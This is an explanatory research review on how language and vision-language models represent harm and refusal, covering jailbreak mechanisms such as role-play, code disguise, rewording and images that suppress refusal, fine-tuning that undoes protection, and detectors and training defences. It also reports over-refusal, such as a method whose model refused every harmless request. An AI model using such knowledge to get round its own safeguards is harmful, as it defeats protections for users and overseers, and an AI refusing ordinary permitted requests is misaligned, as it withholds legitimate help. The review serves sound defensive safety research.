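If a model's activations still show that a request is harmful when refusal fails, a developer can use them to flag the request. The team built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation lies closer to the harmful or the harmless group. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. Latent Guard did about as well or better across the types of jailbreak. The gap was widest on persuasion prompts against Qwen2, where Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8%.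 Latent Guard was also good at spotting harmless requests that a model had refused by mistake. However, it can only work where the model's activations reflect the harm.

### Why the markers matter so much

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that text models rely too heavily on the template markers for their safety decisions. They studied six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same number of tokens.

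First, they added up the attention weight that the last position gave to the markers in each attention head, and compared the totals for harmful and harmless requests. On harmful requests, many heads shifted attention from the request towards the markers.

Then they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a harmful request, replaced the activations at chosen positions with those from a harmless request, and measured the change in the probability that the model would comply:

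effect = P(comply, with patched activations) − P(comply, without patching)

Patching the markers increased compliance more than patching the request did. Part of this difference may come from how language models work in general. The model produces the first word of its answer from the activation at the last marker, so replacing that activation in a late layer would change almost any decision, not just one about safety.

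Removing the markers is a more direct test. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how often three models gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, when parts of the template were missing. The rates differ greatly between models.

| Model | Full template | Without role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
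| Llama | 12.2% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma | 11.6% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen | 17.7% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Models commonly depend on the template, but to different degrees. Llama's rate nearly tripled without the template, while Gemma's rose by only 3 points. Qwen did worst with an incomplete template, so an unfamiliar arrangement of markers can be more damaging than no markers.

The markers also seem to work in places where they don't normally occur. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that open the assistant's turn partway through a model's answers. Harmful and harmless content was much easier to tell apart at the inserted markers than at the surrounding words, and the difference grew as the answer went on. Leong and colleagues also trained probes for harmfulness at the markers, so information about harm is available there. Zhao and colleagues' results are therefore best read as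 showing which property dominates at each position, not that harmfulness is absent from the markers.

This matters for new input channels because the model learned during safety training to use the markers to gather information from typed words. In a spoken request, the vectors just before the markers come from an audio encoder. In a request with a picture, hundreds of image vectors may come before the words or between the words and the markers. Heads that collect evidence of harm from words may give these vectors too little weight, or the vectors may lack the features those heads respond to. Leong and colleagues worked only with typed requests, so this is an inference from their results.

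### Harm that becomes readable during the answer

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the analysis from the prompt to the answer. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of refusals, harmful answers and harmless answers separately. The harmful answers came from a model whose refusal direction they had ablated. The harmful average minus the harmless average gave a harmfulness direction for answers, and the refusal average minus the harmful average gave a refusal direction.

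They then examined three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B, taking readings from the prompt at layer 27 of 32. Role-play prompts lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high. Requests disguised as computer code had low readings on both, much like harmless requests. Reworded requests had a lower harmfulness reading than harmless requests, but their refusal reading was still raised.

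That last result counts against the idea that the refusal reading is the decision to refuse, because the model complied even though the reading was high. Refusal may need more than a high reading at one late layer, or the decision may happen at an earlier layer.

Once the model had started to answer, both readings rose to about the level of other harmful answers for the role-play and reworded requests, but only moderately for requests disguised as code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it failed to recognise the request as harmful. A more cautious interpretation is that the activations reflect the subject of the text. A direction computed from harmful answers would respond to harmful material whether or not that material made the model more likely to stop.

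### Training the two signals to rise together

If jailbreaks work by separating harmfulness from refusal, training might bring them back together. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, fine-tunes a model with LoRA modules for this purpose. For a harmful request, let h be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let r be the same measure for the last marker and the refusal direction. The penalty is

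max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

If h is 0.4 and r is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Most of it comes from the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive value of either measure. Similar penalties apply to the answer. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original behaviour on harmless ones.

The formula pushes both signals up on the same harmful requests, but it doesn't make one trigger the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling comes about indirectly, over many steps of training. The two directions did become more similar in the trained layers.

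The team tested four kinds of jailbreak and had another model score each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1. They measured over-refusal on the XSTest and CoCoNot benchmarks. Each cell gives the result before and after training.

| Model | Average harmfulness | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
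| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

Average scores on general tasks barely changed in the smaller models or the larger Llama, and fell slightly in the larger Qwen. HARC mostly reduced over-refusal in the small models, which is unusual for safety training, but increased it on both benchmarks in the large models. A rival method called RepBend reduced the smaller Qwen's harmfulness score to 0.019, but the model then refused every harmless request in both benchmarks.

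The coupling penalties account for only part of the improvement. Chua and colleagues also trained versions without them, using only the terms for writing refusals and preserving harmless behaviour. On the three jailbreaks in that comparison, these versions achieved about 70% of the full method's improvement in Llama and about half in Qwen. Adding the coupling penalties also reduced over-refusal further.

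HARC was least effective against requests disguised as code, where the score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in the smaller Llama. The method strengthens an existing signal of harm, and these requests produced almost none. Someone with access to the weights could also undo the protection by fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples.

### Could position or wording explain the split?

Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, a word and a template marker. Activations at these tokens differ for many reasons, so a low cosine similarity between the directions proves little. The team also checked every marker and the three tokens before the markers. Only activations at the last token of the request grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all of the models. Position clearly matters, but it alone would not explain why one direction reverses the answer about the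 cake and the other does not.

Chua and colleagues' directions for answers allow a fairer comparison because both are computed from averages over the same tokens. At layer 27, the cosine similarity between harmfulness and refusal was 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Even the lower figure indicates some overlap. The average for harmful answers is added when computing one direction and subtracted when computing the other, so the similarity would be −0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart. In Qwen, refusals seem to lie well beyond harmful answers, roughly along the harmfulness direction.

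How far harm and refusal separate also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions for prompts were most similar around layer 12 and separated only in later layers. Arditi and colleagues found their most effective refusal direction for the closely related Llama-3 8B at layer 12. The direction with the strongest control over refusal may therefore come from a part of the model where harm and refusal are still largely one signal. Across five model families, Chua and colleagues found the clearest separation for prompts in Llama and Gemma, and more overlap in Mistral and Qwen.

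Wording is another possible explanation, since harmful and harmless requests usually come from different datasets. Maruyama and Pace examined this in an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. They computed harmfulness directions in 39 of these copies and measured how often each direction ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, where chance is 0.5. Copies from the start of training, which had learned almost nothing, already scored about 0.9. Rewording the test requests lowered those early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, while the fully trained model still scored highly.

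So a probe can appear to detect harm when it only detects typical words, although a trained model does represent something more. The models' mistakes in Zhao and colleagues' study partly guard against this problem. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about ending a computer process. A direction that tracked only words would tend to group these requests with the harmful ones, but at the end of the request they lay closer to other harmless requests.

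The evidence suggests that a model's signals for harm and refusal can change independently, at least in the later layers of some models, but it does not support two separate systems. Yeo and colleagues' finding that features for harm help to activate features for refusal is consistent with this, because the harm signal can contribute to refusal without always triggering it.

### Two predictions for a new input channel

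When a model fails to refuse a harmful request that arrives through an added input such as an image or speech, its internal harmfulness and refusal readings should help show why. If the model missed the harm, both readings should be low. If it recognised the harm but still didn't refuse, the harmfulness reading should stay about as high as for the typed version, while the refusal reading drops. Research on vision-language models has found a similar split.

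| Test on the new channel | Recognition lost | Recognition intact, refusal missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness reading | Low | High |
| Refusal reading | Low | Low |
| Asking whether the request could cause harm | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Latent Guard | Misses the request | Detects the request |
| Training like HARC | Little to strengthen | Should help |

Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse whether or not it has recognised any harm, so it cannot show whether a model that fails to refuse a harmful picture missed the harm or recognised it. In the first case, the model needs to learn what harmful pictures look like, and in the second, it needs a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing.

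However, a low harmfulness reading may not mean that the model missed the harm in a picture. Zhao and colleagues found the clear harmfulness signal at one position, the last token of the request, using text. If a picture comes after the text, that token is an image vector. The model might also represent harm in pictures along a direction that typed requests don't reveal. Researchers can look for such a direction by training a new probe on closely matched sets of harmful and harmless pictures. If the sets aren't closely matched, the probe may learn to tell dark photographs from bright ones, much as Olmo's early copies separated requests by their words.

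## Does harmful content in a picture reach the refusal mechanism?

When the harmful content is in a picture and the accompanying words are harmless, a model can refuse only if information about the picture reaches the components that produce refusal. In a 2024 comparison, adapted models almost never refused such requests. Many newer models do, and their refusals depend partly on the same neurons as refusals of typed requests. Researchers disagree about how much the two kinds of refusal have in common.

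### The same content as a caption and as a picture

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model caption each one. They then gave three adapted models either the image or its caption and asked for a description of the harmful content. The defence success rate is the share of cases in which the adapted model avoided a harmful answer, as judged by another model. The results for knives were typical.

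| Adapted model | Original text model, caption | Adapted model, caption | Adapted model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.91% | 43.06% | 1.22% |
| InstructBLIP | 30.77% | 30.60% | 0.23% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 89.01% | 88.73% | 5.40% |

The first two columns are nearly equal, so adding image input barely changed the models' safety on text. But very little of that safety carried over to images. No model exceeded 6% on images in any of the seven categories.

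The test measures something narrower than refusal to help with harm. Describing a photograph of a knife or a glass of beer is usually harmless, and a model that declined would often be over-refusing. These models had also learned during training to describe pictures, which may have made them more likely to answer when the input was an image. Still, they treated the same content very differently in the two forms. The harmful answers described what the pictures showed, so the models had evidently taken in much of the content, whether or not they recognised the harm.

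### Where "sorry" becomes likely

Xu and colleagues next looked for the layers that start a refusal when the input is a caption. They applied the model's final step, which turns an activation into word probabilities, to the activation at every layer. If Pⱼ(x) is the probability of the word x at layer j, the change from the layer before is

Dⱼ(x) = log(Pⱼ(x) / Pⱼ₋₁(x))

If the probability of "sorry" rises from 1% to 8% in one layer, its score is log 8, or about 2.1. A word that rises from 20% to 40% scores only 0.7. The team treated refusal as starting at the first layer where an apology word had the highest score in the whole vocabulary. They had told the models to begin with "Sorry" if the input was harmful, so the method may partly locate where a model follows that instruction.

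The last token's attention to the harmful words in the caption peaked in the same layers. To test whether this attention mattered, the team blocked it in five layers at a time. Blocking it in the layers they had identified reduced the defence success rate more than blocking it elsewhere.

They then compared the average activation of an image's tokens with the average for its caption. In the layers that start a refusal, the cosine similarity was well below the score CLIP gave the same image and caption. Xu and colleagues conclude that these layers cannot interpret the image as they would the text. The comparison with CLIP is doubtful, however, because cosine similarities from two different networks are not on the same scale. Image activations can also carry a concept without resembling text, as they did in GLM-5.2.

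In a more direct test, the team added the caption's average activation to every image token. Defence success rose, especially when they did this in the layers they had identified. This shows that refusal still works with a picture present if the right signal appears. It doesn't show that poor alignment had blocked the signal, because the added activation carried the caption's content, and the models were already known to resist harmful captions.

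### Training images to resemble their captions

Text-guided alignment, the method that Xu and colleagues developed from these results, tests the explanation by changing how a model learns to use images. For each training image, one model writes a caption and a search tool retrieves a related text from a collection of about 1.16 million. Let I, C and R be the average activations of the image, the caption and the retrieved text at one layer. Training minimises the sum over all layers of

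−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

together with the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words. The first term rewards an image for resembling its caption. The second adds a larger penalty when the image resembles the caption less than the retrieved text does. If cos(R, C) is 0.4, for example, raising cos(I, C) from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the total from 0.44 to about 0.

The team trained a model this way from Mistral-7B, the text model inside LLaVA-1.6. Its defence success rate on images ranged from 9.48% for blood to 30.83% for guns, while LLaVA-1.6 never exceeded 2%. These rates were 53% to 77% of Mistral's rates on captions, depending on the category. The training included no examples of refusing harmful pictures. On ordinary image tasks, the model scored close to a comparable LLaVA model.

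This is better evidence than the low cosine similarities that alignment matters, because the team changed the alignment and safety improved. Some of the protection may still have come from text, since the collection included 5,000 harmful texts and the model was safer when it received a retrieved text along with the image. Even without that text, it was safer than LLaVA-1.5. We also can't expect the approach to make the model safer with pictures than with text, and Mistral itself resisted fewer than half of the captions about knives.

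### A search for individual neurons

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten newer models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, six of them adapted and four natively multimodal. The study defines a neuron as a single number that an MLP or attention component computes at one layer. Each model has about a million candidate neurons, so the team narrowed them down in stages.

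The researchers first trained a probe to distinguish harmful requests that the model had refused from harmless ones that it had answered, and discarded all other cases. They used the model's behaviour as the label to keep the probe from simply learning to recognise harmful subjects. This could only partly work, because all the refused requests in the comparison were still harmful and all the answered ones were harmless. The probe left about 2,000 candidates per model, and the researchers tested up to 500 of them.

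The next stage, mean-activation patching, tested whether each candidate neuron affected refusal. The team replaced only that neuron's value with its average over harmless requests. They then measured how much this lowered the probability that the first token would begin a refusal, averaged over 250 harmful requests. A neuron counted only if its effect stood out from those of 300 control neurons after a correction for the large number of tests.

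A single search can miss backup neurons, so the team held the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the search, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final total.

Li and colleagues built ViSafe-Detect, a set of 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images, to search for neurons that respond to harmful pictures. They paired every image with the same neutral request so that the text wouldn't reveal which images were harmful. The request said that the picture showed an activity and asked for the steps to perform it. Two language models chose the harmful images from 21,211 candidates, keeping those that were clearly harmful and suited the request.

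Li and colleagues used a second benchmark, ViSafe-Eval, to measure the effects of removing neurons. It combines 472 harmful intents with eight picture conditions, including no picture, a blank one, a harmful scene and the harmful request written out as an image. The accompanying text is the harmful request, an unrelated harmless one or the neutral request for steps. The team kept only intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as typed text, so the results describe cases where text-based refusal already works well.

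### Removing the text neurons

The search with typed requests found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, 88 on average, or roughly 0.01% of the total. In the models whose layers the team mapped, most of these neurons were in the MLPs of the middle layers. Ablating them changed MMLU scores by at most 0.3 percentage points in the seven models tested.

Refusal changed much more. When the typed request was harmful, ablation reduced the average refusal rate from about 92% to 49%, with drops ranging from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. When the request was neutral and only the picture was harmful, the rate fell from about 65% to 46%. The neurons were selected using only typed requests, so this second result is good evidence that harmful pictures reach part of the mechanism that refuses harmful text.

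Some of these neurons may affect how a model words a refusal more than whether it refuses. To check this, Li and colleagues measured refusals in two ways, by searching for stock phrases and by using GPT-4o as a judge. On one set of typed requests, ablation in Qwen3.5-9B lowered the refusal rate by 30.5 points as measured by stock phrases but by only 7.5 points as judged by GPT-4o, so the model was mostly still refusing. In several other models, the two measures fell by similar amounts. The 20-point drop for pictures comes from the judge, so a change of wording alone cannot explain it.

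When Li and colleagues ablated the text neurons, about 70% of the refusals of harmful pictures remained, and the study does not identify what produced them. Li and colleagues call the text neurons the dominant refusal pathway, but for harmful pictures they are dominant only compared with the other neurons the study found. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused only 10% of these pictures before ablation, ablation made no difference.

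### Why the search found so few visual neurons

The same search with pictures confirmed zero to nine neurons per model, and 40 across all ten models, even though it covered one more type of component. Ablating them often reduced refusal of images from the same collection. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating a single neuron cut refusal by 40 points, but it had no such effect on the pictures in ViSafe-Eval. Across the eight models with any visual neurons, ablation changed refusal of directly harmful requests by only about 1 point on average. When a neutral request came with a harmful picture, ablation raised refusal by 5 points on average, with results ranging from a 6.9-point fall to a 24-point rise.

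A neuron that matters for only one dataset is probably responding to something specific to that dataset. BeaverTails-V supplied 82.5% of the harmful images in ViSafe-Detect, so its subjects or photographic style could have dominated the search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a more varied set of images would make their conclusions more general.

Two models had no confirmed visual neurons. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused fewer than 6% of the harmful images in the search, which left few refusals to explain. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90%, but no neuron passed the test.

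Gemma's result suggests that refusal of harmful pictures depends on many neurons with small individual effects. The text neurons also suggest this. As a group they contributed 20 points to the refusal of harmful pictures, yet the search with pictures confirmed at most nine neurons, so it must have missed many that contribute. Testing neurons one at a time misses small contributions that matter together. The search also scored only the first token, so it would have missed refusals in which the model describes the picture before declining. The low counts therefore show that visual refusal is hard to attribute to single neurons, not that it is absent, a distinction Li and colleagues also make.

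### Five directions or fifty

Directions can capture effects that spread over many neurons. Li and colleagues used generalised eigenvalue decomposition to rank directions by how well they separate the activations for harmful inputs from those for harmless ones. They removed the highest-ranked directions at one layer and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the responses. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, alongside the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

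| Directions removed | Typed requests | Random, typed requests | Pictures | Random, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

The effect on typed requests levelled off at about five directions, while the effect on pictures kept growing up to fifty. Going from five to fifty directions added 9 to 35 points for pictures in the four models where Li and colleagues could measure it, but only 1 to 5 points for text. They conclude that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least fifty.

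A comparison with random directions makes those numbers less convincing. Removing one well-chosen direction reduced refusal of pictures by 25 points more than removing a random one, and removing fifty reduced it by 28 points more than removing fifty random ones. So in this model, most of the effect specific to harmful pictures came from the first direction. Much of the further drop in refusal as more directions were removed could come from general disruption, to which refusal of pictures seems more sensitive.

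The figure for text has a different weakness. Removing five directions left nearly all refusals of typed requests in place, so the levelling-off is weak evidence of the mechanism's size. Arditi and colleagues had largely stopped refusal in earlier Qwen text models by removing a single direction, but they removed it at every layer. The comparison is evidence of a difference between text and pictures, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions refusal uses for either. The neuron-level difference appeared in both adapted and natively multimodal models, whereas the comparison of directions covered only four models, all from the Qwen family.

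### Harmful words inside a picture

Li and colleagues found that all ten models refused more often when the harmful request appeared as text in the image than when the image showed a harmful scene. The typed request was neutral in both cases.

| Model | Harmful scene | Harmful request written in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8% | 89.2% |
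| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4% | 61.7% |

They attribute this to the model reading the words, which activates the mechanism it uses for typed text. More generally, they conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request and not on the image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) disputes this conclusion.

Models might, however, refuse pictures of written requests more often because the writing states what the user wants, while a scene leaves the model to work it out. A fairer comparison would use a picture containing a plain written description of the scene. Both versions of Qwen3.5-9B were an exception to the pattern when the typed request was harmless and unrelated to the picture. They refused about 11% of the time when the picture showed a written request and 17.5% when it showed a harmful scene. The other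 eight models still refused more often with the written request. All refusals in this test were over-refusals.

There is independent evidence that writing in an image takes a distinct route through a model. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared models' activations for photographs containing text with their activations for the same photographs after software had erased the text. They found the main directions in which the activations differed and removed them while the models answered questions about the text. This lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by up to 69.6 points. Removing directions found with one set of photographs also impaired reading on two other benchmarks, so the models seem to use a shared route for different kinds of writing.

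The depth of this route depended on the model's design. Phi-4-Multimodal and InternVL3.5, which receive all of their image vectors at the input, were most sensitive in the early layers for photographs of everyday scenes. Qwen3-VL also receives image features at several later layers. Its 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions were most sensitive around the middle, but the smallest version showed its strongest effect near the end.

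In most of these models, words from an image would therefore be available by the middle layers, where refusal of typed requests forms. Steinberg and Gal did not test refusal, but their method could test Li and colleagues' explanation. If models refuse written requests in images because they read the words, removing the reading directions should reduce those refusals and leave refusal of harmful scenes mostly unchanged.

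### Evidence for shared neurons

Two other studies report much more sharing between text and pictures. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined three models that accept text, images and audio. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying its average activity by the size of its effect on the layer's output. In every layer, they took the top 3% of neurons on harmful inputs and excluded any that were also in the top 3% on harmless inputs. They did this separately for text, text with images and text with audio, and called the neurons common to all three lists "modality-universal".

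They tested these neurons by switching them off and measuring the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The table gives results on a benchmark of harmful requests with images.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | VITA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 33.7% |
| Random, same number as the shared neurons | 30.7% | 34.5% |
| All neurons on the image list | 59.1% | 51.4% |
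| Only the neurons shared by all three lists | 52.1% | 50.5% |

The shared neurons produced most of the effect of the full image list in Qwen and nearly all of it in VITA. Switching them off barely changed scores on a general test of multimodal understanding.

Strengthening the neurons had the opposite effect. Tripling their activity in Qwen reduced the attack success rate on the same benchmark from 29.7% to 13.6%, while refusal of harmless but alarming prompts rose only from 41.3% to 42.0%. Yu and colleagues also trained only the shared neurons, which reduced the attack success rate to 12.5%, compared with 25.1% when they trained an equal number of random neurons.

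*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same scoring method to harmful requests in ten languages. It splits the requests by whether the harm comes mainly from the image or the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the neurons for the two kinds of request overlapped by about 70% to 80% within a language. Overlap between languages was lower: about 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German, and 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages. Two random selections of 3% of the neurons would share only about 3% of their members.

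Switching off the selected neurons raised the attack success rate from 30.71% to 51.23% when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 19.57% to 58.44% when it was mainly in the text. Switching off random neurons had little effect. Shi and colleagues also found that strengthening neurons identified from text risks cut the attack success rate on image risks by a relative 45%, and strengthening neurons identified from image risks cut the rate on text risks by a relative 60%.

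That last experiment is weaker evidence of shared neurons than it seems. In another comparison from the same study, safety training only on random neurons reduced attack success on image risks from 30.71% to 7.66%, nearly as low as the 6.19% reached by training the selected neurons. Safety training can evidently work through many different neurons, so a successful transfer does not show that text and pictures normally use the same ones.

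### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because two of the studies tested the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Li and colleagues found 92 text neurons and three visual neurons in it, while Shi and colleagues found that the neurons for text and image risks largely overlapped.

The studies define a safety neuron differently. Li and colleagues count a neuron only if altering it alone changes refusal. The other two teams select neurons because they are active, then test them as a group. In a layer with 10,000 MLP neurons, the top 3% is 300 neurons before any subtraction, more than Li and colleagues confirmed in any whole model. A list of that size can include many neurons with small effects, as well as neurons that respond to harmful subjects without contributing to refusal.

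A more serious difference is that, while locating neurons, Yu and colleagues added a written instruction to every harmful input but not to the harmless ones. They wrote that the request was harmful and that the model should not answer it. Shi and colleagues also used a written instruction to refuse. Neurons that respond to such an instruction would appear on the lists for text, images and audio, whatever the picture or recording contained. The overlap could therefore come partly from the written instruction that all the harmful inputs shared.

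Yu and colleagues explain that jailbreak prompts suppress a model's defences, so the neurons behind those defences might not activate without the instruction. Adding the instruction is a reasonable way to find neurons that can produce a refusal, but it cannot show that a harmful picture activates them by itself. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using only harmful pictures that the model already refused.

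The results from switching neurons off are harder to dismiss because they concern the models' answers to harmful requests with images, but text may have contributed to these results too. Some of Yu and colleagues' test images included written keywords, and many requests combined a picture with harmful typed words. Li and colleagues paired harmful scenes with a neutral request and still found that text neurons mattered, though less than for typed requests.

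These findings fit together if text and pictures share some of the components that carry out a refusal, but pictures activate them less reliably. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports supporting evidence from one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, in which late-layer activations matched the refusal direction most strongly for harmful text and moderately for harmful images. If so, the weak point could be in the components that recognise harm in a picture, or in the link between recognition and refusal. None of the three neuron studies measured harmfulness and refusal separately, so their results don't show which.

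The fault may also lie earlier, in the image encoder or projector. If an encoder discards the detail that makes a scene dangerous, the language model cannot respond to it. Li and colleagues did not test either component because they intervened only in the language model, and the other two teams looked only at MLP neurons.

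## Why can adding a picture change the answer to a written request?

When the harm is in the typed words, the text alone gives a vision-language model enough information to refuse. Yet adding a blank picture, which doesn't change the request, can change the answer. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of answering harmful typed requests by 28.13%. A blank image makes some other models refuse more often, even when the request is harmless.

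Researchers have proposed two explanations for why adding an image sometimes weakens refusal. The image may cause the model to represent a dangerous request as safer than it is. Or the model may still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse it. This is possible because harmfulness and refusal are partly separate signals, as Zhao and colleagues found in text models.

### Evidence for blurred perception

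In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and another adapted model, MiniGPT-4-7B. They prepared each request in two versions, one with an image and one with a written caption in its place, and trained probes to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on the caption versions were right about 90% of the time, compared with only about 65% for probes trained and tested on the image versions.

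The team also tested the caption probe on the image versions, and it was right about 60% of the time. It labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that an image pushes activations towards the side that the model associates with safe text.

The team compared the average change in activations that came with the image to the direction from unsafe text to safe text. The two were closely aligned for unsafe requests that the model answered (cosine similarity above 0.7) and much less so for those it refused (below 0.2). Blank images also pushed activations towards the safe side, so at least part of the effect does not depend on what the picture shows.

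Wei and colleagues object that much of this evidence comes from requests whose harm was only in the picture. Researchers make these requests by replacing the harmful words with neutral ones, such as "this activity", and adding a picture of the activity. Any change in the model's response could come from the new wording. Some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to show in a picture, so the model may have had little to recognise. This objection applies to the 65% result but not to the blank-image results, because Zou and colleagues paired the blank images with requests that were harmful in writing.

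### Refused, answered and harmless

To avoid the problem, Wei and colleagues kept the typed words plainly harmful. They took 7,290 combinations of text and image from two safety benchmarks, HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and added 3,000 harmless examples from LLaVA's training data. They sorted the harmful requests by whether the model had refused or answered, and recorded the last token's activation in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

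The activations formed three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that a model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The first direction separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and the second separated refused requests from answered ones. The activations for answered harmful requests therefore differed from those for harmless requests. In the middle and later layers, simple classifiers sorted the three groups almost perfectly.

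Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings. For example, a model would explain how to do something and then add that it was illegal. Wei and colleagues take these warnings as a sign that the model had recognised the harm, and they call their explanation the "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse" hypothesis.

Neither finding is conclusive. The harmless and harmful examples came from different datasets, so a classifier could separate them by style, much as Olmo's early copies separated requests by their words. The pictures' style probably doesn't explain all of the separation, because Zou and colleagues drew on similar sources and their probe reached only 65% when the harm was in the picture. But vocabulary typical of harmful requests could still account for much of the difference. The separation between refused and answered requests is more reliable evidence, since both groups came from the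 same benchmarks.

The count of warnings is probably too high, because Wei and colleagues searched for general phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to" as well as words such as "illegal" and "unethical". In their sample answer, "it is essential to" introduces both a warning about ethics and a tip on avoiding detection. A real warning near the end of an answer may also reflect what the model has just written, since Chua and colleagues found that harmfulness readings can rise during an answer after being low for the request.

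### An image that lowers only the refusal reading

An example with invented numbers shows how an image could prevent a refusal without hiding the harm. As before, the activation for a typed request is (5, 0) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the refusal reading is 3. We add a harmfulness direction, (0.8, -0.6), at right angles to the refusal direction. The harmfulness reading is 5 × 0.8 = 4. We assume the model refuses when the refusal reading is at least 2.

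An image then changes the activation by (-0.96, -1.28), to (4.04, -1.28). The new readings are

refusal: 4.04 × 0.6 − 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.4

harmfulness: 4.04 × 0.8 + 1.28 × 0.6 = 4

The refusal reading is now below 2, so the model answers, even though the harmfulness reading has not changed. If the image had made the model worse at recognizing harm, the harmfulness reading would have fallen too.

Wei and colleagues measured a shift of this kind in real models. For each layer, they computed a jailbreak direction d from the average activations of the harmful requests that the model had answered and refused. They then compared the activation for each request with and without its image:

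d = (answered average − refused average) / (distance between the two averages)

Δh = activation with image − activation without image

s = Δh · d

The dot stands for projection, so s is how far the image shifts the activation in the direction from refusing to answering. In the example, if d is (-0.6, -0.8), the exact opposite of the refusal direction, then s is 1.6. Subtracting 1.6 × d returns the activation to (5, 0).

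In a real model, d differs from the reversed refusal direction because the two come from different comparisons. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while Wei and colleagues compared two groups of harmful requests, all with images. Whatever Wei's two groups have in common cancels out, which should include much of their harmfulness. Some harmfulness may remain in d if the model tends to answer the milder requests and refuse the worse ones.

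The real shift also includes changes that represent the picture's content. To compare layers, Wei and colleagues divided s by the length of the whole shift. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this ratio was usually above 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones. In the middle and later layers, it was smaller for requests the model refused than for harmful ones it answered. When the team added more random noise to harmful pictures, both the shift and the share of harmful answers fell.

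### Subtracting the shift

Wei and colleagues built a defence, JRS-Rem, from this measurement. It acts just before the model writes its first token, replacing the last token's activation h with h − s·d only at layers where s divided by the length of the shift exceeds 0.2. The team computed d from only 50 answered and 50 refused requests.

The table shows the attack success rate before and after the defence. The typed words were harmful in every case, and each image combined a related scene with written keywords. RedTeam2K is a third safety benchmark.

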